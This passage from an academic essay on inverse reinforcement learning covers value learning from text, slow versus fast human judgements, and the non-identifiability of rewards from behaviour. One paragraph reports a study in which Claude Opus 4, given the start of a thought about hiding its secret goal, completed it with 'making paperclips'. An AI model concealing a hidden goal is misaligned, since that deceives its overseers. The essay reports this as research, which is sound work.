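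Talat and colleagues object more generally that ethics develops through argument and dissent, so an average of current opinions cannot replace it. This objection is strong against using Delphi as a moral authority, but weaker against a learner that only has to model its user's current views, though the learner would still need to update as they changed.

### Finding what matters in a messy situation

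In newer tests, models must give reasons as well as verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting people's judgements is a different skill from reasoning well about morality. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger.

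In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. They had to identify what mattered, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. The researchers chose the best of four to six human responses to each scenario, and 590 other people, who didn't need expertise in philosophy, then judged pairs of responses. No model did significantly worse than the chosen human responses on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, in identifying what mattered. Under the fitted Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer its response to the human one about 58% of the time.

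The published scenarios left out most irrelevant details, which made the important facts easier to find. They might also have been in the models' training data. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new scenarios in which the important facts were scattered among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking them out. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. But it gives a reason to distrust high scores on tidy examples, because a machine that acts in the world has to identify the important facts before it can apply what it knows about values.

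Neither experiment measured how well a model predicts the judgements of particular people or groups it has not encountered. A response that most judges prefer could still suit some judges badly. The judges were also a narrow sample, with 69% living in the United States or Canada.

### What text leaves out

Text mostly records what people say, which does not always match what they do. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose differently when reading a moral dilemma than when acting in a virtual-reality version of it. The woman at lunch might write that she values a quiet hour in the park and still go to the cafe most days. Her words could be the better guide to her values if the cafe is a habit she regrets, or the worse one if she is only describing the person she would like to be. A learner trained only on text cannot compare her account with where she actually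 goes. Training on people's choices in psychology experiments can add some evidence of behaviour, but it does not show how people act over a whole life.

People also write about unusual events far out of proportion to how often they happen. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, and it completed the thought with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal. The model apparently took it from what people write about AI. It could fill gaps about human life in the same way, using the quarrels and betrayals that make good stories, and miss much of what people quietly care about every day.

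Text also doesn't represent everyone equally. All five datasets behind Delphi drew at least partly on Reddit, and Talat and colleagues found that the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American wherever the datasets gave that information. A model trained on a much wider range of text may be able to imitate an Indian farmer as well as a Silicon Valley programmer. But its imitation of the farmer will rest partly on what other people have written about farmers, which he may never have had the chance to correct.

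Yudkowsky raised a related problem in his discussion with Barnett. The values he would most want in a powerful machine include accepting correction from people and having little unintended effect on the world, and he thinks the training text lacks these values because humans don't have them. Another commenter replied that people do write about such ideas, so a model can learn what they mean. That probably lets a developer describe the behaviour it wants, but the model still has few examples of anyone living by those values.

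A pretrained model can imitate people who disagree about almost everything, so someone has to choose which of them it should follow. Anthropic makes much of that choice for Claude in a 20,000-word constitution. That is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but changing a few sentences of it could change which side the model takes in a dispute that millions of people have written about. A model can learn from text the arguments on each side and a good estimate of how many people hold each view, but the authority to choose between them has to come from elsewhere.

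## The view that the problem should be defined before data are gathered

Some IRL researchers think it is too early to gather data because they have no statement of what a machine should learn from a person's life, comparable to the account in Anthropic's constitution of what the company wants its model to do. A reader of Wehner's post on data for IRL argued that a machine that learns values needs a model of the world and a way to find people, and what they want, within that model. The reader expected this to require specially collected human feedback, but thought nobody could say which feedback without better ideas about what the AI should be doing. Wehner agreed that "focusing too much on gathering data now would be a mistake" (*All of Jan Wehner's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong).

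### What a dataset fixes in advance

Anyone who builds a dataset has to decide what counts as a state or an action and what each label means. *IRL in General Environments* points out that IRL researchers often leave the choice of actions unspecified.

Those decisions depend on a theory of values. Suppose three researchers study the same 300 lunches. The first thinks values concern outcomes, and records whether the woman went to the cafe or the park. The second thinks they concern experience, and records the noise, the company and her mood. The third thinks only considered judgements count, and asks her each evening whether she is glad she went. If the field later settles on the third theory, the first researcher's data will be of little use, because nobody can go back to those evenings and ask her whether she was glad.

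Labels depend on a theory in the same way. According to a comment on *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Google employs thousands of professional raters to judge its search results and trains them to follow a 200-page handbook that defines a good result. If Google changed that definition, the raters' old scores would still be accurate under the old one, but Google would need new scores.

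The level at which a value is described also matters. The discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* includes the example of a woman who wants to stay healthy. With today's medicine, a machine that aimed to keep her organs in their normal state would do about as well as one that aimed at her health. If technology later allowed her to replace her organs with better artificial ones, the two aims would conflict. She might accept the replacement if she values health, but would refuse if she values keeping her body as it is. Today's data would not show which she values, because both aims have so far led to the same choices.

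The essay responds to a plan by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong to combine people's many partial preferences into a single utility function. It compares value learning to building a dam. An engineer first learns how water, steel, concrete and earth behave, then draws the overall design, and only then fills in the details. The essay objects that nobody yet knows much about "the steel and water of value learning", so a detailed plan, and the data gathered for it, might have to be redone.

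This argument is stronger against labels than against recordings. If a researcher keeps the video of the woman's lunches, someone with a better theory can label it again. But the video won't show what she was thinking, and it covers only the people and hours that the researcher thought worth filming.

### Testing the decisive obstacles first

Erik Jenner, the reader who doubted that context was a crucial obstacle, gave Wehner a different reason to hold back. He argued that IRL can make AI safe only if researchers solve several separate problems, and nobody knows whether all of them can be solved. Jenner advised starting with the problems most likely to make the approach fail, such as people's poor planning and limited knowledge. If either makes IRL hopeless, researchers should find out before they spend a year on something else.

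A made-up example shows how much the order matters. A team has to collect a dataset, which takes 12 months and has a 90% chance of success. It also has to check whether a rough model of human planning is good enough for IRL, which takes 3 months and has a 20% chance of a favourable answer. The project needs both, so its overall chance of success is 18% whichever comes first. A team that starts with the dataset can expect to spend

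12 + 0.9 × 3 = 14.7 months,

while one that starts with the check can expect to spend

3 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.4 months.

A team generally saves the most time by starting with the part that has the highest chance of failure per month of work. Large datasets take a long time to collect, and collecting one rarely shows that the whole approach will fail, so a team following this rule would collect them late.

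Jenner's example of a decisive test needs no human data. He suggested asking how much a slight error in the model of human planning would distort the learned reward, and how much harm would follow. If even slight errors are catastrophic, IRL is in serious trouble, because any model of human planning will be crude. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes the first question mathematically.

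He also advised Wehner to concentrate on problems that ordinary trial and error will not catch. A machine that has never observed people in hospitals will probably make obvious mistakes there, and somebody can then collect more data. But if a machine learns from behaviour that rests on false beliefs, it may look fine at first and go wrong so slowly that nobody notices in time to fix it.

Jenner raised two other obstacles that more data on behaviour would not remove. One is building a machine that pursues what it has learned without exploiting errors in its reward model. The other is working out which of the machine's concepts correspond to the things people care about. Jenner was sceptical of IRL as a way to make AI safe and expected preference comparisons to work better, so a bad result in an early test would have mattered less to him than to Wehner.

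### Can data supply the definition?

Researchers who wait for a definition before gathering data may wait forever. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that nobody is likely to write down a good specification of human values just by thinking hard, since even small errors in one can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates, so well-chosen data might produce the definition that critics want first.

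A commenter on the essay about Armstrong's agenda described how this could work. The machine would list every reasonable way to generalise from what people have told it so far, construct examples where those generalisations give different results, such as the noisy room with good coffee, and ask people about them. It would continue until it was confident enough about what they want in the case at hand.

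The essay gave two answers. The first is that examples alone never determine how to generalize beyond them. If a network has learned to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary code, nothing in those examples ensures that it will give the right code for 33. That ability has to come from the network's design or from additional information, and for human values somebody has to work out what that design or information should be. The second answer is that people are poor sources on the questions that matter most. When asked what an AI should do with the distant future, they contradict themselves, and they haven't spent nearly enough time thinking about it.

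### A project to predict considered judgements

An earlier attempt to collect data for AI alignment dealt with people's lack of time to think. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict what people would conclude after careful thought. They called these conclusions *slow judgements*, and called the judgements people make in about 30 seconds or less *fast judgements*. A student may like a video lecture after half a minute and change her mind once she has checked its facts. A website that recommends lectures based on clicks and likes learns mostly from fast judgements, although the student would prefer recommendations based on slow ones.

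They also had a longer-term aim. An AI system that imitates human decisions is promising only if those decisions are careful. Evans's 2017 slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after, for example, five days of thought. He warns that optimising for easily collected signals, such as quick reactions, might work at first but would eventually lead the agent away from what the person would approve of after that thought.

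A slow judgement could take five hours of thought and research, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with the University of Oxford. At that rate, a million labels would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. Evans and colleagues hoped that a small number of slow judgements and many fast ones would be enough.

In one task, volunteers did *Fermi estimation*, which means working out a rough answer from general knowledge. They judged, for instance, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and were not allowed to look anything up. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The correct answers came from calculation for the first task and from professional fact-checkers for the second.

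The volunteers used a web app called ThinkAgain, which gave them feedback on their accuracy. For each question, they entered the probability that the statement was true. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. On political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The app recorded all three answers. Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

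**The prediction problem.** If h(q, u, 2) is person u's slow judgement on question q, and ĥ(q, u, 2) is an algorithm's prediction of it, the algorithm's score is the average of

(h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2))²

over all the slow judgements in a test set, so lower is better. The target is what this person would conclude, whether or not it is true. The algorithms trained on fast, medium and slow judgements. In one version of the test they had all the slow judgements in the training set, and in another they had slow judgements for only about 3% of the pairs of person and question.

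| Prediction method | Fermi, all slow judgements | Fermi, about 3% | Political, all slow judgements | Political, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
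| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The nearest-neighbour, matrix and neural methods are all forms of *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's answers from those of people who answered similarly, much as a film service predicts ratings. The Bayesian regression uses only other people's answers to the same question, ignoring who is answering and what the question says. The last row comes from a model that had access to whether each statement was true, and predicted the average answer people give to true or false statements.

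The best methods kept about two thirds of their improvement over always predicting 50% when nearly all the slow judgements were withheld from them. This may be a sign that quickly gathered data are useful, or it may only mean that people's slow answers were much like their fast ones. It is more worrying that the Bayesian regression did as well as any other method, or nearly so, because it treats everyone alike and cannot make predictions about a question nobody has answered. A machine that learns values would have to deal with both individual differences and new questions.

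### What went wrong, and what the team advised

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. They advised anyone continuing the work to choose tasks that require more research and in which each additional bit of work improves the answer slightly, because people otherwise have little reason to keep going.

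They also could not distinguish differences between people from noise. When they ranked users by accuracy on half of the Fermi data and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally good. The median user had answered only five questions in each task. The answers also contained little information, since people given a true statement mostly chose a probability between 60% and 100%. The team recommended collecting many more answers from each person, adding practice questions, wording questions more clearly, and allowing richer responses such as ratings on a scale or written reviews.

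The algorithms made little use of the questions' content. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the language models the team tried tended to memorise the examples. The team suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgements, or choosing a task on which pretrained language models already did well. Today's models have been trained on far more text about geography and American politics than any model the team could have used, so a successor project might not need millions of questions. This supports the case for waiting, because the advice about how much data to collect depended on the algorithms of 2018.

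The pilot study showed some of the trouble in advance. In it, 250 paid participants per task gave 37,562 responses in total to 1,000 questions. Evans reported that extra time made people both more accurate and more confident. On political statements, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to rise, and even the most accurate fifth did not improve after about 200 seconds. However, the pilot was misleading about individual skill. It seemed to show "plenty of variation", but in the main study this variation was indistinguishable from chance.

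Evans's slides say that the team was most interested in judgements that depend on preferences, which are neither true nor false. The dataset instead covered factual questions, such as Fermi estimates, and even flawless data on these would not have measured those judgements. The team chose factual questions partly because known answers make certain experiments possible. It did try a third task, in which machine-learning researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

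The project's cost is uncertain. A later set of slides, also called *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, presents the project as a lesson in how to "spend a million dollars cleverly and get no conference paper out of it". The slides name no presenter and call the team "they", so this is probably somebody else's joke and not the team's estimate. The team credited a much smaller grant, of $227,212 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, though the project may have had other money. Ought published the data and code on GitHub, but few other researchers seem to have built on them. The project had only 10 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, in August 2026.

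Supporters of defining the problem first can point out that the labels matched a convenient proxy for the real target. But the team had defined its prediction problem with a precise formula, and still had to collect answers to learn that they would change so little in eight minutes. A pilot of a few hundred people was a reasonable way to find this out, and far cheaper than a dataset of millions.

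### Benchmarks and pilots

Wehner agreed that collecting data on a large scale was premature, but he still thought it useful to study what data IRL would need. Such study identifies what makes IRL hard, and researchers can then try to design algorithms that overcome the difficulties or discover that IRL is unworkable. His example of the key and the chest exposed a weakness in a standard algorithm without requiring any human data.

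*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* argues that the amount of data needed should shape experimental priorities today, and that theorists can make progress on estimating it without running experiments. If a machine needs only a few thousand judgements, experts can check each one, but if it needs hundreds of millions, somebody has to design a process that catches careless mistakes automatically. The post treats giving AI the right objective as a problem of data quality. One commenter objected that it is no more a data problem than a cosmic-ray problem, since the right cosmic rays striking a processor would also give an AI the right objective. The objection is fair, because perfect labels would solve the problem only if somebody already knew what a perfect label was.

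A benchmark, a shared test with fixed rules, can help researchers define a problem before anyone has a full theory. One proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, uses games. The learner receives recordings of people trying to get the highest score, including everything they saw and every button they pressed. It then plays the game itself, and the researchers measure how many points it gets. The learner never sees the score, either in the recordings or while playing. If it outplays the people it learned from, it has separated at least some of their mistakes from their aims.

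Wehner wanted a widely accepted benchmark that would include many of the difficulties in his post, because researchers otherwise tend to choose easy tests that suit their own algorithms. To build one, its designers must say what would count as success, and others can then dispute their answer. If the designers are wrong, a game is far easier to replace than years of records of people's lives.

But a game benchmark equates what people want with their score. A player may lose on purpose to a child or wander off to look at the scenery, and the benchmark would count both as errors. A learner could also do well just by guessing that games reward players for winning. People's values in life are harder to guess, so doing well on the benchmark would be weak evidence that the learner could infer them.

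A benchmark of this kind or a pilot doesn't commit researchers to a theory for long, so the prematurity argument is a weak objection to either, or to studying data needs on paper. It is a reason not to pay for millions of labels whose meaning depends on a theory that researchers expect to replace.

### Records that cannot wait

Recordings of the same people over decades are an exception, because nobody can collect them later. If researchers decide in 2046 they need to know how people's wants change between ages 20 and 40, they will have the records only if somebody started recording in 2026. Otherwise they will have to wait until 2066, or ask 40-year-olds to remember what they wanted at 20, which is a different kind of evidence.

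Jenner advises testing the decisive obstacles first. This saves time when one team must do its tasks in sequence and loses nothing by waiting. Neither condition holds for a study of this kind, which needs only a little work each year and can run while others test whether IRL is hopeless. If they find that it is, preference comparisons or some later method might still use the records.

Researchers may still record the wrong things, especially if they keep only scores on a fixed list of questions. They can reduce this risk by also keeping people's own descriptions of what they were trying to do and what happened, so that later researchers can relabel them. In a long-running study, they can also change the questions as theories change, which a one-off dataset does not allow. Researchers could ask a woman who joined at 20 a question at 35 that nobody had thought of when she joined. Her answer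 would reflect her views at 35, but they could compare it with 15 years of records of what she had said and done.

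## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they err?

Even a record of people's lives from age 20 to 40 would contain only what they did and said. A learner would still have to decide which actions served their wants and which were mistakes. If behaviour alone cannot settle that, a longer record will not settle it either.

### Three women at lunch

Two other women, with different wants and different noise parameters β, could leave exactly the same record as Ann, the woman in the lunch example.

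| | Value of the cafe above the park | β | Chance of choosing the cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann likes the cafe | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Beth likes it half as much but is twice as consistent | 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| Carol dislikes it, and tends to pick what she likes less | −1 | −1 | 73% |

The probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. That product is 1 under all three hypotheses, so no number of observed lunches can change the odds between them.

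Confusing Ann with Beth does little harm at lunch, since both would rather go to the cafe. The mistake matters only if a machine has to weigh Beth's lunch against somebody else's, because it would overestimate how much she minds missing the cafe. Confusing Ann with Carol is much worse, because a helpful machine would take Ann to the cafe every day and keep Carol away from it.

The record is consistent with Carol, though hardly anybody would take her seriously as an explanation. Researchers exclude her in advance when they require β to be positive.

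### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and slips. A pair is compatible with her policy π when p(R) = π. To set aside how much data a learner needs, they assume it already knows her whole policy and how the world works, so it can predict everything she will do.

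Their first result is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, which is the whole proof. A complete record of Ann's life is therefore compatible with her wanting good coffee, wanting to be fired or wanting nothing. Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, because they show that a learner without assumptions has no reason to prefer one answer to another.

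Bayes' rule does not get round this. To judge a reward function by the behaviour it predicts, the learner has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p).

P(p) is the probability the learner assigns to each planner before seeing any behaviour. The left-hand side is undefined without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this requirement to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

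They also apply an earlier theorem on how much a machine risks by acting in such ignorance. *Regret* is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. For a single lunch with rewards between −1 and 1, a machine that takes the woman to the cafe risks the maximum regret of 2, because she may hate the cafe and love the park. A machine that flips a coin to choose between them has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

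### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same facts, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that choosing the simplest pair does not identify the right one. They measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Three absurd pairs of planner and reward are compatible with any policy. In each, the planner either uses only the immediate reward or ignores the reward entirely.

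| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and gives out π | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts out of pure habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always errs |

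The proof compares the lengths of programs. Adding a short step that applies the planner to the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs need only the policy and a few more lines of code. Suppose the shortest program for Ann's policy takes a million bits and each extra step takes 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the absurd ones take at most about 1,000,100, which puts them among the simplest explanations of her behaviour.

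The second half of the proof uses Carol's case again. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with Ann's policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed pair takes only a few more bits to describe than the original, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

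These results depend on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the right pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly, but nobody has a full account of what makes a language reasonable. They also try other measures. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the three absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three, but it allows mixtures that use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

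They conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence concerns how much detail such a pair must contain. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's errors would have to include that difference and thousands like it.

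The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. In physics, the shortest description of everything that has happened probably uses the laws of nature and the starting conditions, since a list of events would be far longer. If the shortest description of Ann's behaviour likewise uses her actual wants and way of planning, then the sensible pair is about as simple as any. But that assumes her brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, which evolution may not have produced.

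Even then, the learner could not rule out the reversed pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability and the minus signs add ten bits, the original pair is about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one. But engineers often write planners that minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward, and in a language built around cost functions, the original pair would need the minus signs instead.

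### A table of everything a person would do

Christiano had reached a similar difficulty by asking what would remain unsolved with unlimited data and computing power. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the learner receives a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem "wide open", and still very tough when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

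He explains that machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but the table is already perfectly accurate. Nothing in it shows which parts of her behaviour to discard, so the model of her errors is, in his phrase, "the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is really optimising doesn't help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

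Christiano's claim is weaker than the theorem. He reports that nobody has a solution. He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might conceivably produce one, but finds it more likely that the science would show the question to be badly defined. His version also helps in judging proposed solutions, because the table includes what the person would say, such as Ann's answers if someone asked whether she liked the cafe or was glad she went.

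### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Suppose somebody does supply the correct model of the human, including β. Several reward functions can still produce the same behaviour, but they now belong to a single family. Two reward functions lead to the same policy whenever

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′) | s, a].

Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and the last term averages Φ over the states the action may lead to. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. It raises the value Q(s, a) of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the noisy-rationality formula gives the same probabilities as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the proof and credits economists with showing in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity left. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous worlds, and add that the reward for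 events that never occur also cannot be inferred from behaviour.

For example, let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the cafe and zero elsewhere. Suppose Dora gets 10 units more than Ann from each visit to the cafe but dislikes the walk there by 9 units more. The visit comes one step after the walk, so when Dora sets out, she discounts the extra 10 units to 9, which cancels her extra dislike of the walk. She and Ann behave identically as long as both always find a table and return to their desks afterwards.

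If the cafe is full half the time, the two women have to turn back to the desk on half their walks, and their behaviour starts to differ. Dora still loses 9 extra units on the walk but can expect to gain only 4.5 extra. A learner that mistook Ann for Dora would predict that Ann would go much less often on busy days.

A price cut would not reveal the mistake. If the cafe gives both women a voucher worth one unit, their rewards still differ only by shaping, and they still behave alike. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that several important kinds of prediction still hold in this way even though the reward function remains ambiguous.

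In a world of ten places and five actions, a reward function contains 50 numbers, but a policy contains only 40 free numbers, because the five probabilities in each place must add up to 1. The missing ten are the values of Φ, one for each place, and no number of observations of the same policy can supply them.

### How economists remove the ambiguity

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They infer what people want from a series of choices to predict, for example, how a new tax would affect those people. In their standard model, a person always takes the best action, but her reward includes a random shock only she can see. Kang proves that this model is equivalent to causal entropy IRL if the shocks have a certain bell-like distribution, so an outsider would see the same pattern of choices under either model.

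Their usual remedy is an *anchor action*, which is one action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine was part of the model. If the anchor action a₀ is worth zero and β is 1, the learner recovers everything else in three steps:

1. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference in value between the actions: Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a₀ | s).
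2. The anchor gives the overall value V of each state, because only one V satisfies V(s) = −ln π(a₀ | s) + γ × E[V(s′) | s, a₀] in every state.
3. Subtracting the future from each action's value leaves its immediate reward: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[V(s′) | s, a].

Suppose Ann eats lunch in the cafe 60% of the time, in the park 30% and at her desk 10%, and every lunch leads to the same afternoon. If we set the value of eating at her desk to zero, the cafe is worth ln 6, or about 1.8, and the park ln 3, or about 1.1.

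Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can fit any behaviour with or without it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but may make wrong predictions. If eating at her desk is actually worth −2 to Ann, the cafe is worth −0.2. If she could go home instead, which is worth zero to her, she would, but the learner would expect her to choose the cafe.

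Good anchors exist in some settings. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, where the anchor was to stop reading, and somebody who stops plausibly gets nothing more from the story. In most of life, it is hard to name an action whose reward is known in every situation.

Observing the same wants in a second world can also remove the ambiguity, as the busy cafe did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently different worlds, or two different discount factors, determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. The ambiguity remains if two shaping functions Φ and Ψ, other than constants, satisfy

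Φ(s) − γ₁ × E₁[Φ(s′) | s, a] = Ψ(s) − γ₂ × E₂[Ψ(s′) | s, a]

for every state and action, where the subscripts mark the two worlds. The same change to the reward would then be invisible in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out the exact conditions for two or three people who share a reward function. In an experiment, it is easy to put the same robot in two worlds. Finding two people who want the same things and differ only in patience is much harder, and the learner would have to know in advance that they did.

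Some IRL methods assume that rewards depend only on the state. One of them, adversarial IRL, trains a network to tell the expert's moves from the machine's, and splits the network's score into a reward and a shaping term. Rawat and Rust report that a simulated four-legged robot trained on such a reward found a new way to crawl after researchers disabled two of its legs, while one trained by a related method that doesn't split the score failed completely. Kang shows that the split is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action always has the same result in a given state, the states are sufficiently connected, and the training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition means that Ann could like or dislike being at the cafe, but could not mind the walk there.

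All these remedies also require the learner to know what people believe about the consequences of their actions. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the learner in the small world of ten places must also infer 500 probabilities, one for each combination of place, action and next place, from the same 40 numbers in the policy.

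Researchers can also infer what people believe by assuming what they want. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Knowing either what people want or what they believe helps to reveal the other, but a record of actions does not supply either as a starting point.

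The standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that they prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off and switch to the smaller one when it comes near. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally cannot learn enough about such a person's reward function to identify her best policy, even if the learner's model of her is right. By contrast, with constant discounting, shaping leaves the best policy in the original world unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard models, so theorems that assume those models may not apply to real people.

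### Are the missing assumptions few and uncontroversial?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* to work out what people want. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that no observation can supply. They hope a few such assumptions and enough data would be sufficient. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

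The essay *Normative assumptions* gives anchoring as an example. Almost everyone regards it as a bias, and almost nobody claims that people truly value paying more for chocolate when their social security number is high. Even the single assumption that β is positive rules out Carol and everyone else who systematically picks what they like least.

This is a good reply to the most alarming version of the theorem. A learner that gives serious weight to the possibility that Ann wants to be fired has a badly chosen prior, and its designers can fix that without settling any deep question. But people agree much less about the cases where a learner would need help. Most would accept that Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, prefers on average what is good for him, and still disagree about whether his smoking is a mistake.

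Armstrong and Mindermann cite several studies of such disagreement. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people break a standard rule of rational choice, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also tend to miss their own biases. Even if people agree that something is a bias, the learner still needs to know how large it is to correct for it. The learner might estimate the size of some biases from a person's behaviour in several tasks, but this requires further assumptions.

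### Beliefs, regrets, reasons and brains

Actions are not the only evidence about what people want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, the same action fits two opposite desires. Alice is playing poker against Bob (not the smoker) and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 hands he could have would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers.

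Asking Alice who she thinks is winning would separate the two explanations, which observing any number of identical calls could not do. She wants the money if she expects to win, and is interested in Bob if she expects to lose. Asking about beliefs could help with the smoker too. If he refuses a treatment because he believes it won't work, his refusal is weak evidence of how much he values his health.

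Regret bears more directly on mistakes, and *Normative assumptions* proposes it as one of the main ways in which people define their own rationality. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that a smoker values smoking and plans well, or that he values his health and plans badly. If both explanations predict the same smoking, watching him leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the learner also assumes that he is four times as likely to express regret if smoking is a mistake, three separate expressions of regret raise the odds to 64 to 1 that he values his health and plans badly.

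However, the figure of four comes from the assumption, not from the record. A man who enjoys smoking might say he regrets it because his doctor expects him to. Since Christiano's lookup table includes everything a person would say, the no-free-lunch theorem covers statements about beliefs, regrets and reasons as well as choices. If Carol reversed her words along with her choices, she would say she was glad she went to the cafe.

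Speech still helps in practice, because a learner can interpret statements on many subjects with one assumption, that people's accounts of themselves are usually sincere and roughly informed. Without speech, it might need a separate assumption for each kind of mistake. The assumption about speech is weakest where people deceive themselves, or where their answers change with the order of the questions, as they do in some surveys.

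Brain measurements differ from observations of behaviour because they are not part of a person's policy. Two people could behave identically in every situation and have different processes in their brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the programs can see that the first Alice wants to win and the second wants to lose.

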